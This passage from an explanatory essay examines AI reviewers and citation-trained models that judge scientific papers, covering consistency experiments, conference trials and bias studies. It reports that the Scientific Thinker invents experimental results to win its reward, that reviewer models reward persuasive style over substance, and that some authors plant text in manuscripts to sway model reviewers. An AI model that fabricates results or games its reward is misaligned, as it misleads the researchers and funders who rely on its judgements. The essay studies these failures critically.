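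NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the review.

To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own view of the paper

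With reviewer leniency removed, the reviewers' shared view of a paper and their individual views each accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The average scores from two committees of three reviewers should then have a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. A likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another, so part of the apparent shared view is shared only within that committee.

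Reviewers would still sometimes disagree even if they were more careful. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that even co-authors disagree about the merit of papers they wrote together, and suggests that there may be no objectively right answer.

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations best (0.25), perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to cite.

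Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the narrow range of scores among accepted papers weakens any correlation with citations. Citations are also only a form of credit, so the result does not show that reviewers misjudged significance. But a model that learned to reproduce the small score differences between accepted papers would have learned something that did not predict even their later citations.

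### The limit on agreement

No model can predict which reviewers a paper will happen to get, so the most it can learn is the view that reviewers share. In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. A model that knew the shared view perfectly would have a correlation with one committee's average of

√0.586 ≈ 0.77

If scores follow bell curves and the model accepts as many papers as the committee does, it would match about 83% of that committee's decisions. The second committee matched 77%, and so would a program that rejected every paper, since the committees accepted only about 23%. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of the committee's accepted papers that the model accepts and the share of its rejected papers that the model rejects, so a program that rejects every paper scores 50%.

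A model that scored far above the limit would probably have seen the decisions during training. The limit would also apply to a model with better judgement than the reviewers, because the test would count it as a mistake if the model recognized an important paper that they had rejected.

ICLR has not run such an experiment, so its limit is less certain. Huang estimates from the scores that new reviewers would change 20–25% of ICLR's decisions. This is probably too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for papers like those in the 2021 experiment, where the real figure was 26.6%.

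### How a model reviewer works

Developers can make a model reviewer either by training a model on papers paired with their published reviews or by prompting a general model, which means giving it written instructions without changing the model itself.

The best-known example is the Automated Reviewer, which its developers only prompted. It is part of the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The Automated Reviewer works as follows:

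1. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini model the text of a paper and the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers.
2. The model lists strengths and weaknesses, and scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and recommends acceptance or rejection.
3. The program repeats this until it has five independent reviews.
4. The model then acts as area chair, reads all five and makes the final decision.

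Yamada and colleagues tested the AI Scientist's automated reviewer by comparing its decisions with ICLR's. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the underlying model, o4-mini, might have seen in training, and others from 2025, which it could not have seen. They then compared the reviewer's performance with that of the second committee in the NeurIPS experiment.

| | Accepted papers it also accepts | Rejected papers it also rejects | Balanced accuracy |
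|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

Yamada and colleagues describe this as comparable to human reviewers, while noting that the two conferences had different papers. The balanced accuracy is comparable, but the Automated Reviewer and the human committee make opposite kinds of errors. One committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted, whereas the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. If a conference accepted 350 of 1,000 papers, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 580 of the 1,000, and half of those would be papers the conference had rejected.

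A developer can correct such leniency by setting a threshold. The model scores papers that the conference has already accepted or rejected. The developer finds the score above which the model accepts the same share as the conference did, then tests that threshold on other papers. This changes how many papers the model accepts but not how it ranks them, so a model that ranks papers poorly will still accept the wrong ones, though fewer of them.

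Comparisons with single reviewers need care too, because an average score is less noisy than one person's score. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested an earlier version, which prompted GPT-4o, on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. The model's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers correlated at only 0.14 with each other. At that level of agreement, one reviewer would correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, which is higher than the model's 0.18. The 0.14 also looks low beside Huang's estimate that differences between papers explain 38–58% of the variation in ICLR scores.

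Newer model reviewers come much closer to human scores. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes one that was run on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its scores had a correlation of 0.57 with average human ratings on 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026, which is almost exactly how well the two NeurIPS committees agreed in 2021. It matched 76% of the conference's decisions, about as many as Huang estimates a second committee would. When it ran on MiniMax M2.7 instead, the correlation was 0.48 and it matched 67% of decisions.

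This reviewer also guides an AI system that revises papers, then scores each revision. By Goodhart's law, the system may learn to raise its scores without improving the research, and a reviewer that agrees well with people on ordinary papers could still misjudge papers revised to score well.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review for 49% of papers, and at least as good as the worst human review for 73%. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the human reviewers did, but were correct less often.

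### Trials at conferences

ICLR 2025 cautiously tried using language models to comment on reviews instead of papers. CSPaper's *Your review may have been co-authored by AI* explains that a program sent feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, and that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see this feedback. The conference chose the reviews at random. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Prestige over merit* that 27% of reviewers changed their reviews in response.

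The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a general conference on artificial intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system prompted a leading language model in stages to assess the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and then to criticize and revise its own review. The model could run code and search the literature. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer.

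Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points, was for finding technical errors. They preferred the human reviews for not dwelling on minor issues and for making fewer errors of their own. Their most common written complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

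Answering was voluntary and respondents knew which review was the AI's, so enthusiasm or hostility may have affected their ratings. But a separate test found the same weakness. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert errors into published papers and checked whether the system's reviews mentioned them. The reviews mentioned 76% of the correctness errors and 45% of the significance errors. The stage devoted to significance had detected 53% of the significance errors, so the final reviews omitted some that the system had already found.

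NeurIPS planned a more rigorous trial for 2026. For each paper, it would randomly assign reviewers to work without a language model, consult one freely, or consult one with structured guidance. Area chairs would then rate the reviews without knowing how the reviewers had worked, which would remove the main weakness of the AAAI survey.

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. A model trained on those reviews will learn partly to match the output of other models. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) found that AI-assisted reviews also raised papers' scores and acceptance rates.

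Conferences have begun to enforce limits on the use of language models in peer review. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference rejected 497 papers in 2026 because reviewers connected with them had broken rules on AI use that they had agreed to. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use a model to write or edit a review must also submit their own original assessment. If they comply, ICLR will still have human assessments to train and test models on. Some authors have tried to influence model reviewers through the text of their manuscripts, and conferences treat this as misconduct.

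### Affiliations and writing style

Agreement with human scores doesn't show what a model's scores depend on, so researchers have tested models with experiments like the one Huber and colleagues ran on human reviewers.

Howell and colleagues took ten papers from the journal *PNAS* and replaced the authors' names with invented ones, with affiliations at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities nearby. They used GPT-4o-mini without training it on reviews, and sent it each combination 50 times for each of five tasks, including scoring the paper as an editor and as a reviewer.

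Affiliation with the little-known universities lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, and raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. The drop in the editor's score appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and remained statistically significant after Howell and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. The evidence for an effect on rejection was weaker. The rate of recommended rejections for women, relative to men, was 1.6 percentage points higher at the little-known universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

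These effects are tiny compared with the effect of a laureate's name on human reviewers, but the *PNAS* papers had already passed review, and a small penalty matters more for a paper near the threshold. Removing names and affiliations may not be enough to prevent these effects. GPT-4o-mini could at first tell who had written six of the ten papers from the text alone, because earlier versions or news about them had entered its training data. Howell and colleagues had to reword the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognizing the papers.

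Writing style has a larger effect. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from NeurIPS and ICLR papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or confident language. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. People who checked a sample agreed that the style changes nearly always preserved the substance.

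Ji and colleagues tested four general models by prompting alone. On average, these models scored the version with better substance higher in 50% of comparisons, and in 55% when the weaker version had the more persuasive style. Ties count as failures, so 50% is not equivalent to guessing, but it is still poor. The models differed greatly. With no background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B recognized better substance 86% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 2%.

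Ji and colleagues also tested OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained to write scientific reviews. With no background literature, OpenReviewer recognized better substance 16% of the time. It preferred a plainly written strong idea to an embellished weak one 61% of the time, compared with 1% for the original Llama. When it also received abstracts from the same field, it gave almost every version the same score and failed both tests completely.

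Adding a separate model that identifies an idea's style and warns the judge not to reward that style partly fixes the problem. With this warning, the general models recognized better substance 76% of the time and resisted persuasive style 90% of the time. Ji and colleagues had trained the added model on the styles used in the test, so it may do less well with unfamiliar ones. None of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may be less easily swayed by style.

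### Ratings from 6,749 scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, sought ratings from people who knew the problem well, whereas conference scores come from whoever was available to review. They had language models propose hypotheses on the questions addressed in recent preprints. They then invited the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say whether they would adopt them. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, mostly in biology and medicine.

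Bao and colleagues then prompted three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the literature, to rate the same hypotheses. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. The models scored nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, even when told to use the extremes.

They also trained a reward model on the scientists' preferences between pairs of hypotheses. On new pairs, the biology version picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers submitted to the same conference was better.

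The comparison suggests that models can learn scientists' judgements better from examples than from instructions. It does not show that the reward model judges better than a human reviewer, because the reviewers were comparing whole papers with different colleagues' opinions. If scores follow bell curves, reviewers who agree on about 61% of pairs have a correlation of about 0.34, so a prompted model's correlation of 0.35 may not be far below what another expert would achieve.

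Scientists also rated hypotheses close to their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel, and were more willing to adopt them. A reward model trained on such ratings may learn this bias and score ideas higher when they are close to what the scientists in its data already believed.

### Consistency and shared errors

The main argument for model reviewers is consistency. For half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, acceptance depended partly on which committee read them, and a model that applies the same standard to every paper would reduce that element of luck. Some respondents at AAAI praised the AI reviews as more objective and consistent than human ones. A model is also easier to audit. Howell and colleagues could submit the same manuscript thousands of times under different names, which nobody could do with a human reviewer. A developer who has measured a bias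 can then try to remove it.

Reviewers can be consistent and still judge papers badly. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree perfectly, but they would choose badly because the number of references is a poor measure of a paper's quality.

Averaging several reviews helps only with errors that the reviewers don't share. If each review's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviews have a correlation of *c*, the error in the average of *n* reviews has variance

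σ²[c + (1 − c)/n]

With five independent reviewers, *c* is 0 and the variance falls to 20% of its original value. If the five reviews come from one model and *c* is 0.6, it falls only to 68%, and adding more reviews could not bring it below 60%. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews all come from o4-mini, so they are likely to share many errors. Human reviewers share errors too, such as a respect for famous universities, and a model trained on their scores can learn those errors while losing the disagreements that sometimes let a good paper through.

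Those disagreements matter because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found 427 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 but that had appeared in other journals or conferences. Suppose reviewers tend to undervalue a certain kind of work, so that a good paper of that kind has a 20% chance of acceptance at each conference. If four conferences decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If all four rely on the same model and the model rejects the paper once, it will probably do so every time.

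Consistency is most useful for questions with a definite answer, such as whether an equation is wrong, and the AAAI reviews also did best on these. They were weakest on significance, where a conference has more to gain from judges who make different mistakes. If a model and two specialists disagree about a paper's importance, the area chair has a reason to read the paper, but five similar scores from one model would give the chair no such reason.

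## Language models trained on citations and journal rank

Conference scores come from a few reviewers who judge a paper before anyone has used it, while citations come from scientists who later had a reason to mention it. Citations and journal rank are also public, even in fields that keep their reviews secret. In 2026 two groups of researchers trained language models on these records, and both concluded that AI can learn "scientific taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

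### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues trained a model, Scientific Judge, on 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them from physics. The two papers in a pair belong to the same specialty and appeared at about the same time, but one has at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. The model reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

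In the main test the gaps were wider, and the Judge had to pick the right paper twice, once with the papers in each order. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The version built on Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion adjustable numbers, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% after training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so a strong general model can evidently already predict a good deal about what gets cited.

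| Test of the 30-billion version | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The papers from 2025 matter because the Judge's training data may include what became of older ones. In one published example, it ranks a 2015 paper on quantum computing higher partly because the paper's algorithm was later widely studied. The Judge still scored 81.4% on papers that appeared after Qwen3-30B's release, which could not have been in its training data. Memorization therefore doesn't explain the result, although these papers were less than eleven months old when Tong and colleagues counted their citations.

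The ICLR test was easier than it sounds, because it used only papers from the top and bottom tenth by average rating and left out those on which reviewers disagreed or felt unsure. The typical gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One pair matched a theoretical paper on neural networks, rated 10, with a paper on building a list of emotional words in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, rated 0. The Altmetric score counts mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues themselves say it measures attention, not quality.

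They also tested more closely matched pairs. In 541 pairs, both papers involved the same computer science professor and came from the same specialty and the same three months. In another 245, the papers had similar titles and abstracts, as measured by an embedding. Training improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the set and the size of the model. The 4-billion-parameter model had gained 19.2 points in the main test, so much of that gain may have depended on differences between authors or topics. The sets of pairs also differed in other ways, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

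### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter version of the Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research. The Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The Judge compares every idea with the other seven, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

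Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training. Their instructions were to choose which of two papers would have more citations, and by majority vote they chose the Thinker's 81.5% of the time. The result shows that the Thinker learned to write ideas that other language models predict will be cited. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

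Most of the improvement did not require citation data. When Tong and colleagues replaced the Judge with the same model before its citation training, the resulting Thinker still beat the original 73.0% of the time. Training the Judge on citations raised the win rate by another 8.5 points.

The published examples suggest that the Thinker could also win by inventing results. Its abstract for one idea reports successful tests in mathematics, programming and science, but no such tests had taken place. The untrained model invented results too. The Judge learned from real abstracts, where strong results are a good reason to expect citations, so it may reward whichever invented results are more impressive. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the Thinker's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

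The citation-trained system of Kale and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it leaves out experimental results and compares only ideas for the same research goal. The researchers also removed about 32,000 reviews and surveys from their data. But adding a fashionable method to an idea can still give it an advantage.

### Journal rank in eight social sciences

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on where papers appeared. They object that citations take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige, whereas publication records a decision the journal's editors made at the time.

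Gong and colleagues sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". Management specialists among the authors ranked that field's 19 journals themselves. In the other seven fields, specialists nominated journals for each tier. The team then checked these nominations against citation measures and existing lists of good journals, so the labels meant to replace citations were partly based on them.

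Each article became a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without methods, results, authors or journal. The models learned to predict the tier from roughly 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field and were tested on articles published after June 2025. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model's accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while leading general models averaged about 32% across the fields.

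In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each. Individual experts chose the right tier 36.2% of the time. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie. The best trained model, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2% on all 120 pitches.

### What it means to beat the experts

The correct answer in this contest is the journal's rank, so an editor who recognizes an important idea in a pitch from a "limited" journal is marked wrong, as is one who finds a pitch from an "exceptional" journal trivial. The model's 59.2% shows that it predicts where management papers appear better than the panel does, which could help an author decide where to submit. It doesn't show that the model would choose better papers for a journal to print.

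The editors who originally accepted these articles had also read the methods and results. A good question with a weak study behind it may end up in a minor journal, and nobody could tell from the pitch that the study was weak. The panel and the model both had to estimate the study's quality, but the model had been trained on 4,479 labelled management pitches and could learn which kinds of question usually come with a publishable study.

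Much of the gap also comes from where people draw the lines between tiers. The experts agreed moderately well about which pitches were better than others, but hardly at all about which of the four labels to use. In a second test, Gong and colleagues showed models two management pitches at a time and asked which was better. GPT-4.1 scored 84.3% after training, up from 76.0% before, although untrained models were close to chance at naming tiers. This suggests that the models could already do most of the ranking, and that training on tiers taught them where management journals put the boundaries. Gong and colleagues did not report the experts' accuracy on such pairs, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

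The models' ability was also largely specific to a field. Those trained on management had average accuracies between 32.4% and 37.9% when predicting tiers in the other seven fields, not far above guessing. A general ability to recognize good research questions should have transferred better. The models may partly have learned which subjects each journal publishes and used the subject to guess the tier. Testing them on journals absent from the training data would help settle this.

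Gong and colleagues propose using such models to sort papers while people concentrate on the uncertain cases. The models suit this task in one respect, since they are more confident when they are right. The most confident tenth of their predictions matched the journal's tier 94.6% of the time on average. But people would then give the least attention to papers that look most like what a leading or a minor journal usually prints. They would be unlikely to see an important idea that looks like typical work from a minor journal.

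### Why training on credit produces expected credit

Suppose that three papers look the same to a model, and they go on to receive 5, 10 and 45 citations. The model has to make one prediction for all three. If its training penalizes the square of each error, the best prediction is the average, 20. In general, the prediction that minimizes this error for a paper with text *x* is

prediction(x) = average credit of papers with text x

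which statisticians call the expected credit given the text. The Judge learns from pairs, so it estimates which paper probably has more citations, and the models trained on journals estimate the probability of each tier. The same reasoning applies to both.

Averaging removes the effect of luck that can't be inferred from the text, such as a famous scientist happening to praise one of the three papers at a congress. The prediction still reflects causes of credit that can be inferred from the text, because using them makes it more accurate. The size of a topic is one such cause, since any abstract reveals its topic.

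The wheat and cassava tests described earlier are equally significant, but one paper has 200 citations and the other has 20 solely because of the size of their topics. If the Judge trains on this pair, it earns the reward every time by picking the paper on the crop that attracts more research, but only half the time if it correctly rates the papers as equal and picks at random.

Across many pairs, this pressure can make a good judge of significance worse. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs, the topics are the same size and the more significant paper has more citations. In the other 40, one topic is much larger and the paper on it always has more citations, but that paper is the more significant one in only 20 pairs.

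| What the model uses | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|
| Topic size only | 70 |
| Significance only | 80 |
| Both, in the way that best predicts citations | 100 |

A model that starts with perfect knowledge of significance would score 80%, and further training would teach it to choose the less significant paper in 20 pairs. We can't tell from the Judge's score of 82.7% which of these models the Judge resembles, since any of them could reach a similar score with different numbers or a few more mistakes.

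Gong and colleagues provide a real example of a model learning credit in this sense. They trained one version on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on recent ones. Its accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the version trained on newer articles, and it labelled about 50% too many pitches "exceptional". They attribute this to growing competition for space in top journals. The model had learned an idea's chance of appearing in a top journal, which falls when journals receive more submissions, even though the idea is no less significant.

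Predicting citations accurately also doesn't show that citations are a good measure of significance. The Judge did best in mathematics, at 89.7%, but British assessment panels' scores agreed with citations much less for mathematics papers than for chemistry papers. Even perfect predictions of citations would therefore often differ from the panels' scores.

### Other kinds of acclaim and matched pairs

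Tong and colleagues treat the results on ICLR scores and Altmetric attention as evidence that the Judge has learned something general about scientific value. It may have, but a model that had learned only to recognize fashionable topics would also improve on all of these tests, because people cite papers on those topics more, write about them more online, and may well give them better reviews. The Altmetric result is the weakest evidence because attention is close to popularity by definition.

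The ICLR result is better evidence for significance, because reviewers read the whole paper before it had many citations and considered significance among other things. But the set contains only the best and worst tenth of papers, so the model may just be recognizing competent work. Separating significance from popularity requires testing on papers that rank high on one and low on the other.

Because the pairs were matched, the Judge can't be relying only on a paper's age or on differences between fields, such as higher citation rates in some of them. It also can't be relying only on a professor's reputation, because its advantage persisted when both papers had the same professor. However, one of those papers could still have had a more famous co-author or come from a project with a company.

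Matching abstracts by topic rules out some explanations for a difference in citations, but not topic size. Papers on wheat and cassava diseases, for example, would be close in an embedding because they share most of their vocabulary, yet the numbers of people who might cite them differ greatly. Matched papers can also differ in writing style, type of paper and how fashionable their methods are.

The Judge's defenders could also point to the versions that Tong and colleagues trained on computer science papers alone. The 30-billion-parameter one improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Knowing which topics are popular in computer science would help little in predicting physics citations, so this version must have learned something broader. It may have learned to recognize ideas that open up other problems, or it may have learned that people in every field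 cite software, general methods and papers with clearly written abstracts.

### Clues about what the models use

The Judge's written reasoning openly refers to popularity. It compared a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on extracting information from scientific text, and chose the Gemini report for its "brand power" as well as its scope and immediate impact. The prompt contained no author names, but the product name identified the company. In another pair, the Judge chose a report on a language model over a paper on formally verified learning, which it described as rigorous and valuable but too specialized to attract broad attention. Tong and colleagues praise this choice for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield".

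Both answers were correct, because the task was to predict citations. The written reasoning may not reveal everything that determines the Judge's choice, and a few examples can't show how often it uses such cues. They do show that the Judge can distinguish in writing between a paper's value and the attention it is likely to get, and that its training rewards it for choosing the paper likely to get more attention.

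In a more systematic study, *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Google's Gemma 2 summarize computer science papers in three sentences each. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. Finally, they built decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about these features, to distinguish papers in the top quarter by citations from those in the bottom quarter.

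The trees were correct about 68% of the time. Their features included one for surveys and reviews, which appeared in all three versions of the experiment, and one for the names of popular technologies such as big data, cloud computing and the internet of things. Others concerned methods or academic language. When the trees predicted journal rank instead, they relied heavily on features for the research field, such as mobile phone standards and electricity grids, but also on features for methods such as randomized trials.

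McCoubrey and colleagues describe these features as part of how language models represent quality, but their experiment shows only that the models use them to represent text and that they predict citations. Nobody had trained these models to judge papers, and the Judge may rely on other features. Researchers also had to name each feature by inspecting examples, and they found several ambiguous. But the study does show which features are available to a model trained on citations. A survey can be very useful without containing any discovery, and naming a popular technology makes a paper easier to find without making it better. Experts' choices also suggest that citations can reflect something other than significance. Chemists who picked out significant papers from an old journal issue gave few votes to a heavily cited coatings method.

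### Agreement with scientists and the quality of ideas

Two other projects avoid citations and compare models' choices with what scientists decided to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write research proposals, and checked how closely the proposals resembled the papers people published in those areas in 2026. They describe this score as a measure of agreement with human papers, and accept that a proposal unlike any 2026 paper could still be a good direction that nobody had taken.

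The models' ideas overlapped with those in the 2026 papers only 18% as much as the papers' ideas overlapped with one another. The models' proposals often addressed the same problems as people did but seldom took the same approach. To find out whether the unusual proposals were any good, eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5.

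Proposals that matched a human paper and those that didn't both scored about 11 points below the papers on this overall rating. Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals less likely to succeed, putting them 26 points below the papers, compared with 15 for the matched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. The success ratings support this conclusion, but the reviewers belong to the same community and correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores.

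Differences between the models are a clearer warning against treating agreement as merit. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest average rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rating, 46.9, and matched far fewer. Anyone choosing a research assistant by matching score would therefore have chosen the lowest-rated model, though with six models this pattern could be a coincidence.

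In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a description of a recent machine learning paper's results and two possible next steps, one that its authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. They showed each pair in both orders, and eight models picked the recommended step both times in 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. Always choosing the option worded more like the description would have scored 80%, so a model could do very well on this test without any research taste.

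Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct. They also reject citations as a target because, they argue, citations reflect visibility and prestige more than quality. In 24 of the 80 cases, at least four models consistently preferred the direction the authors didn't choose. Without doing the research, nobody can tell whether the models shared a bias or the authors missed the better option.

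### The verdict of a community over time

The strongest reply to these doubts is that no better standard exists. Tong and colleagues refer to David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Individual scientists disagree a great deal. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which journal reviewers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. But thousands of scientists, each deciding over many years whether a result is useful in their own work, may together judge better than any of them alone. Fashions and quarrels fade over that time, while scientists keep using the work that helps them. On this view, a claim that the community has undervalued a paper is one more opinion, with less evidence behind it than the community's judgment.

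This is a good argument for taking a long record of use seriously, but the models did not learn from such a record. The Judge's training pairs include papers that were only about a year old, and every paper in its test on new papers was less than two years old. A journal's decision comes before the wider community has used the work. If time removes the effects of fashion, such early verdicts are the wrong ones to train on. Training only on papers that are at least thirty years old would fit the argument better, though the model would learn the tastes of an earlier period.

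Waiting longer also doesn't correct an error that the judges share. If a thousand groups study one disease and a hundred study another, papers on the first will gain more citations than papers on the second every decade. Hume wanted judges who were experienced and free from prejudice, but anyone who writes a paper can add to a citation count, including people who sell citations.

Mendel's case supports only part of the argument. Biologists did eventually recognize his work, so their verdict in 1910 was much better than their verdict in 1890. But they changed their minds because new experiments on heredity gave similar results, not because opinions about his paper had slowly accumulated. His results had been significant all along. If the community can discover that it was wrong, its verdict is evidence of significance but can't be what makes work significant.

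The evidence will also get weaker if people act on these models. Suppose funders use a model trained on citations to choose projects. More scientists will then work on the topics it rates highly, papers on those topics will get more citations, and the next model will be trained on those citations. After a few rounds, the scientific community's citations would partly reflect earlier models' ratings.

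The defence therefore works best for modest uses, such as helping a reader choose which of a thousand new papers to open first. It is much weaker as a reason for training an idea generator on predicted citations, because the training will reward whatever raises the prediction, including features unrelated to significance.

### Tests that could separate significance from credit

As a simple first step, researchers could test a program on the Judge's pairs, giving it only the number of papers published on each topic in the previous two years. If it scored 75%, topic popularity would explain much of the Judge's accuracy. If it scored close to chance, popularity would be a less serious worry than it seems.

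Papers with delayed recognition would provide a harder test. Researchers could pair papers that scientists ignored for twenty years and then found important with papers from the same field and date that were popular at first and soon forgotten. A model that had learned to predict early popularity would choose the forgotten ones. With 400 pairs, a result more than about five percentage points from 50% would be unlikely to occur by chance. The model's training data would have to end before the recognition came, or the model could reproduce the known outcome, as the Judge did with the quantum algorithm. Later recognition is still a form of credit, so the test would favour significance over early popularity but would not measure significance directly.

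Simultaneous discoveries are useful for testing because both papers report the same result. In the races to solve protein structures, the losing team's paper received about a fifth fewer citations. The Judge is given publication dates, so researchers could show it both abstracts with the true dates and then with the dates swapped. If its choice follows the earlier date, it has learned the priority rule. Ignoring the dates would not be enough to show good judgment, because a model that could not judge importance would ignore them too. Researchers would also need to test whether the Judge can tell an important protein from an unimportant one, for example by comparing its choices with whether drug designers later used the structures.

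Editing abstracts takes less work and can test one cue at a time. Researchers could replace "Gemini" with an unknown name, or change wheat to cassava without changing the stated benefit to farmers. They could also change only the benefit. A model's judgment of significance should depend on the benefit, not on the name or the crop. Experiments have already shown that grand language can influence reviewer models more than substance does. But somebody must first decide which cues should matter, and scientists may reasonably disagree about some of them, such as a method's popularity.

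The most independent test is to carry out the research. Zhong and colleagues cite work in which language models' ideas lost some of their initial advantage over human ideas once researchers tried them. A test of judgement could use such outcomes. Each contestant, human or AI, would design experiments for several open-ended research tasks and draw conclusions from them. The same coding agent would run everyone's experiments, and contestants would be scored on how much progress they got from their computing time.

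This would be much better evidence of judgement than a prediction of citations, because an experiment works or fails regardless of whether anyone admires it. But it would cover only part of what people mean by taste. Because the tasks would come with their goals, the test would measure skill at finding the better route to a goal, but not at choosing the goal most worth pursuing. It could still settle whether learning what gets cited helps a model to find out what works, which Tong and colleagues leave open. Researchers could give the Judge and the same model before citation training equal computing time, let each choose which experiments to run, and compare the results.
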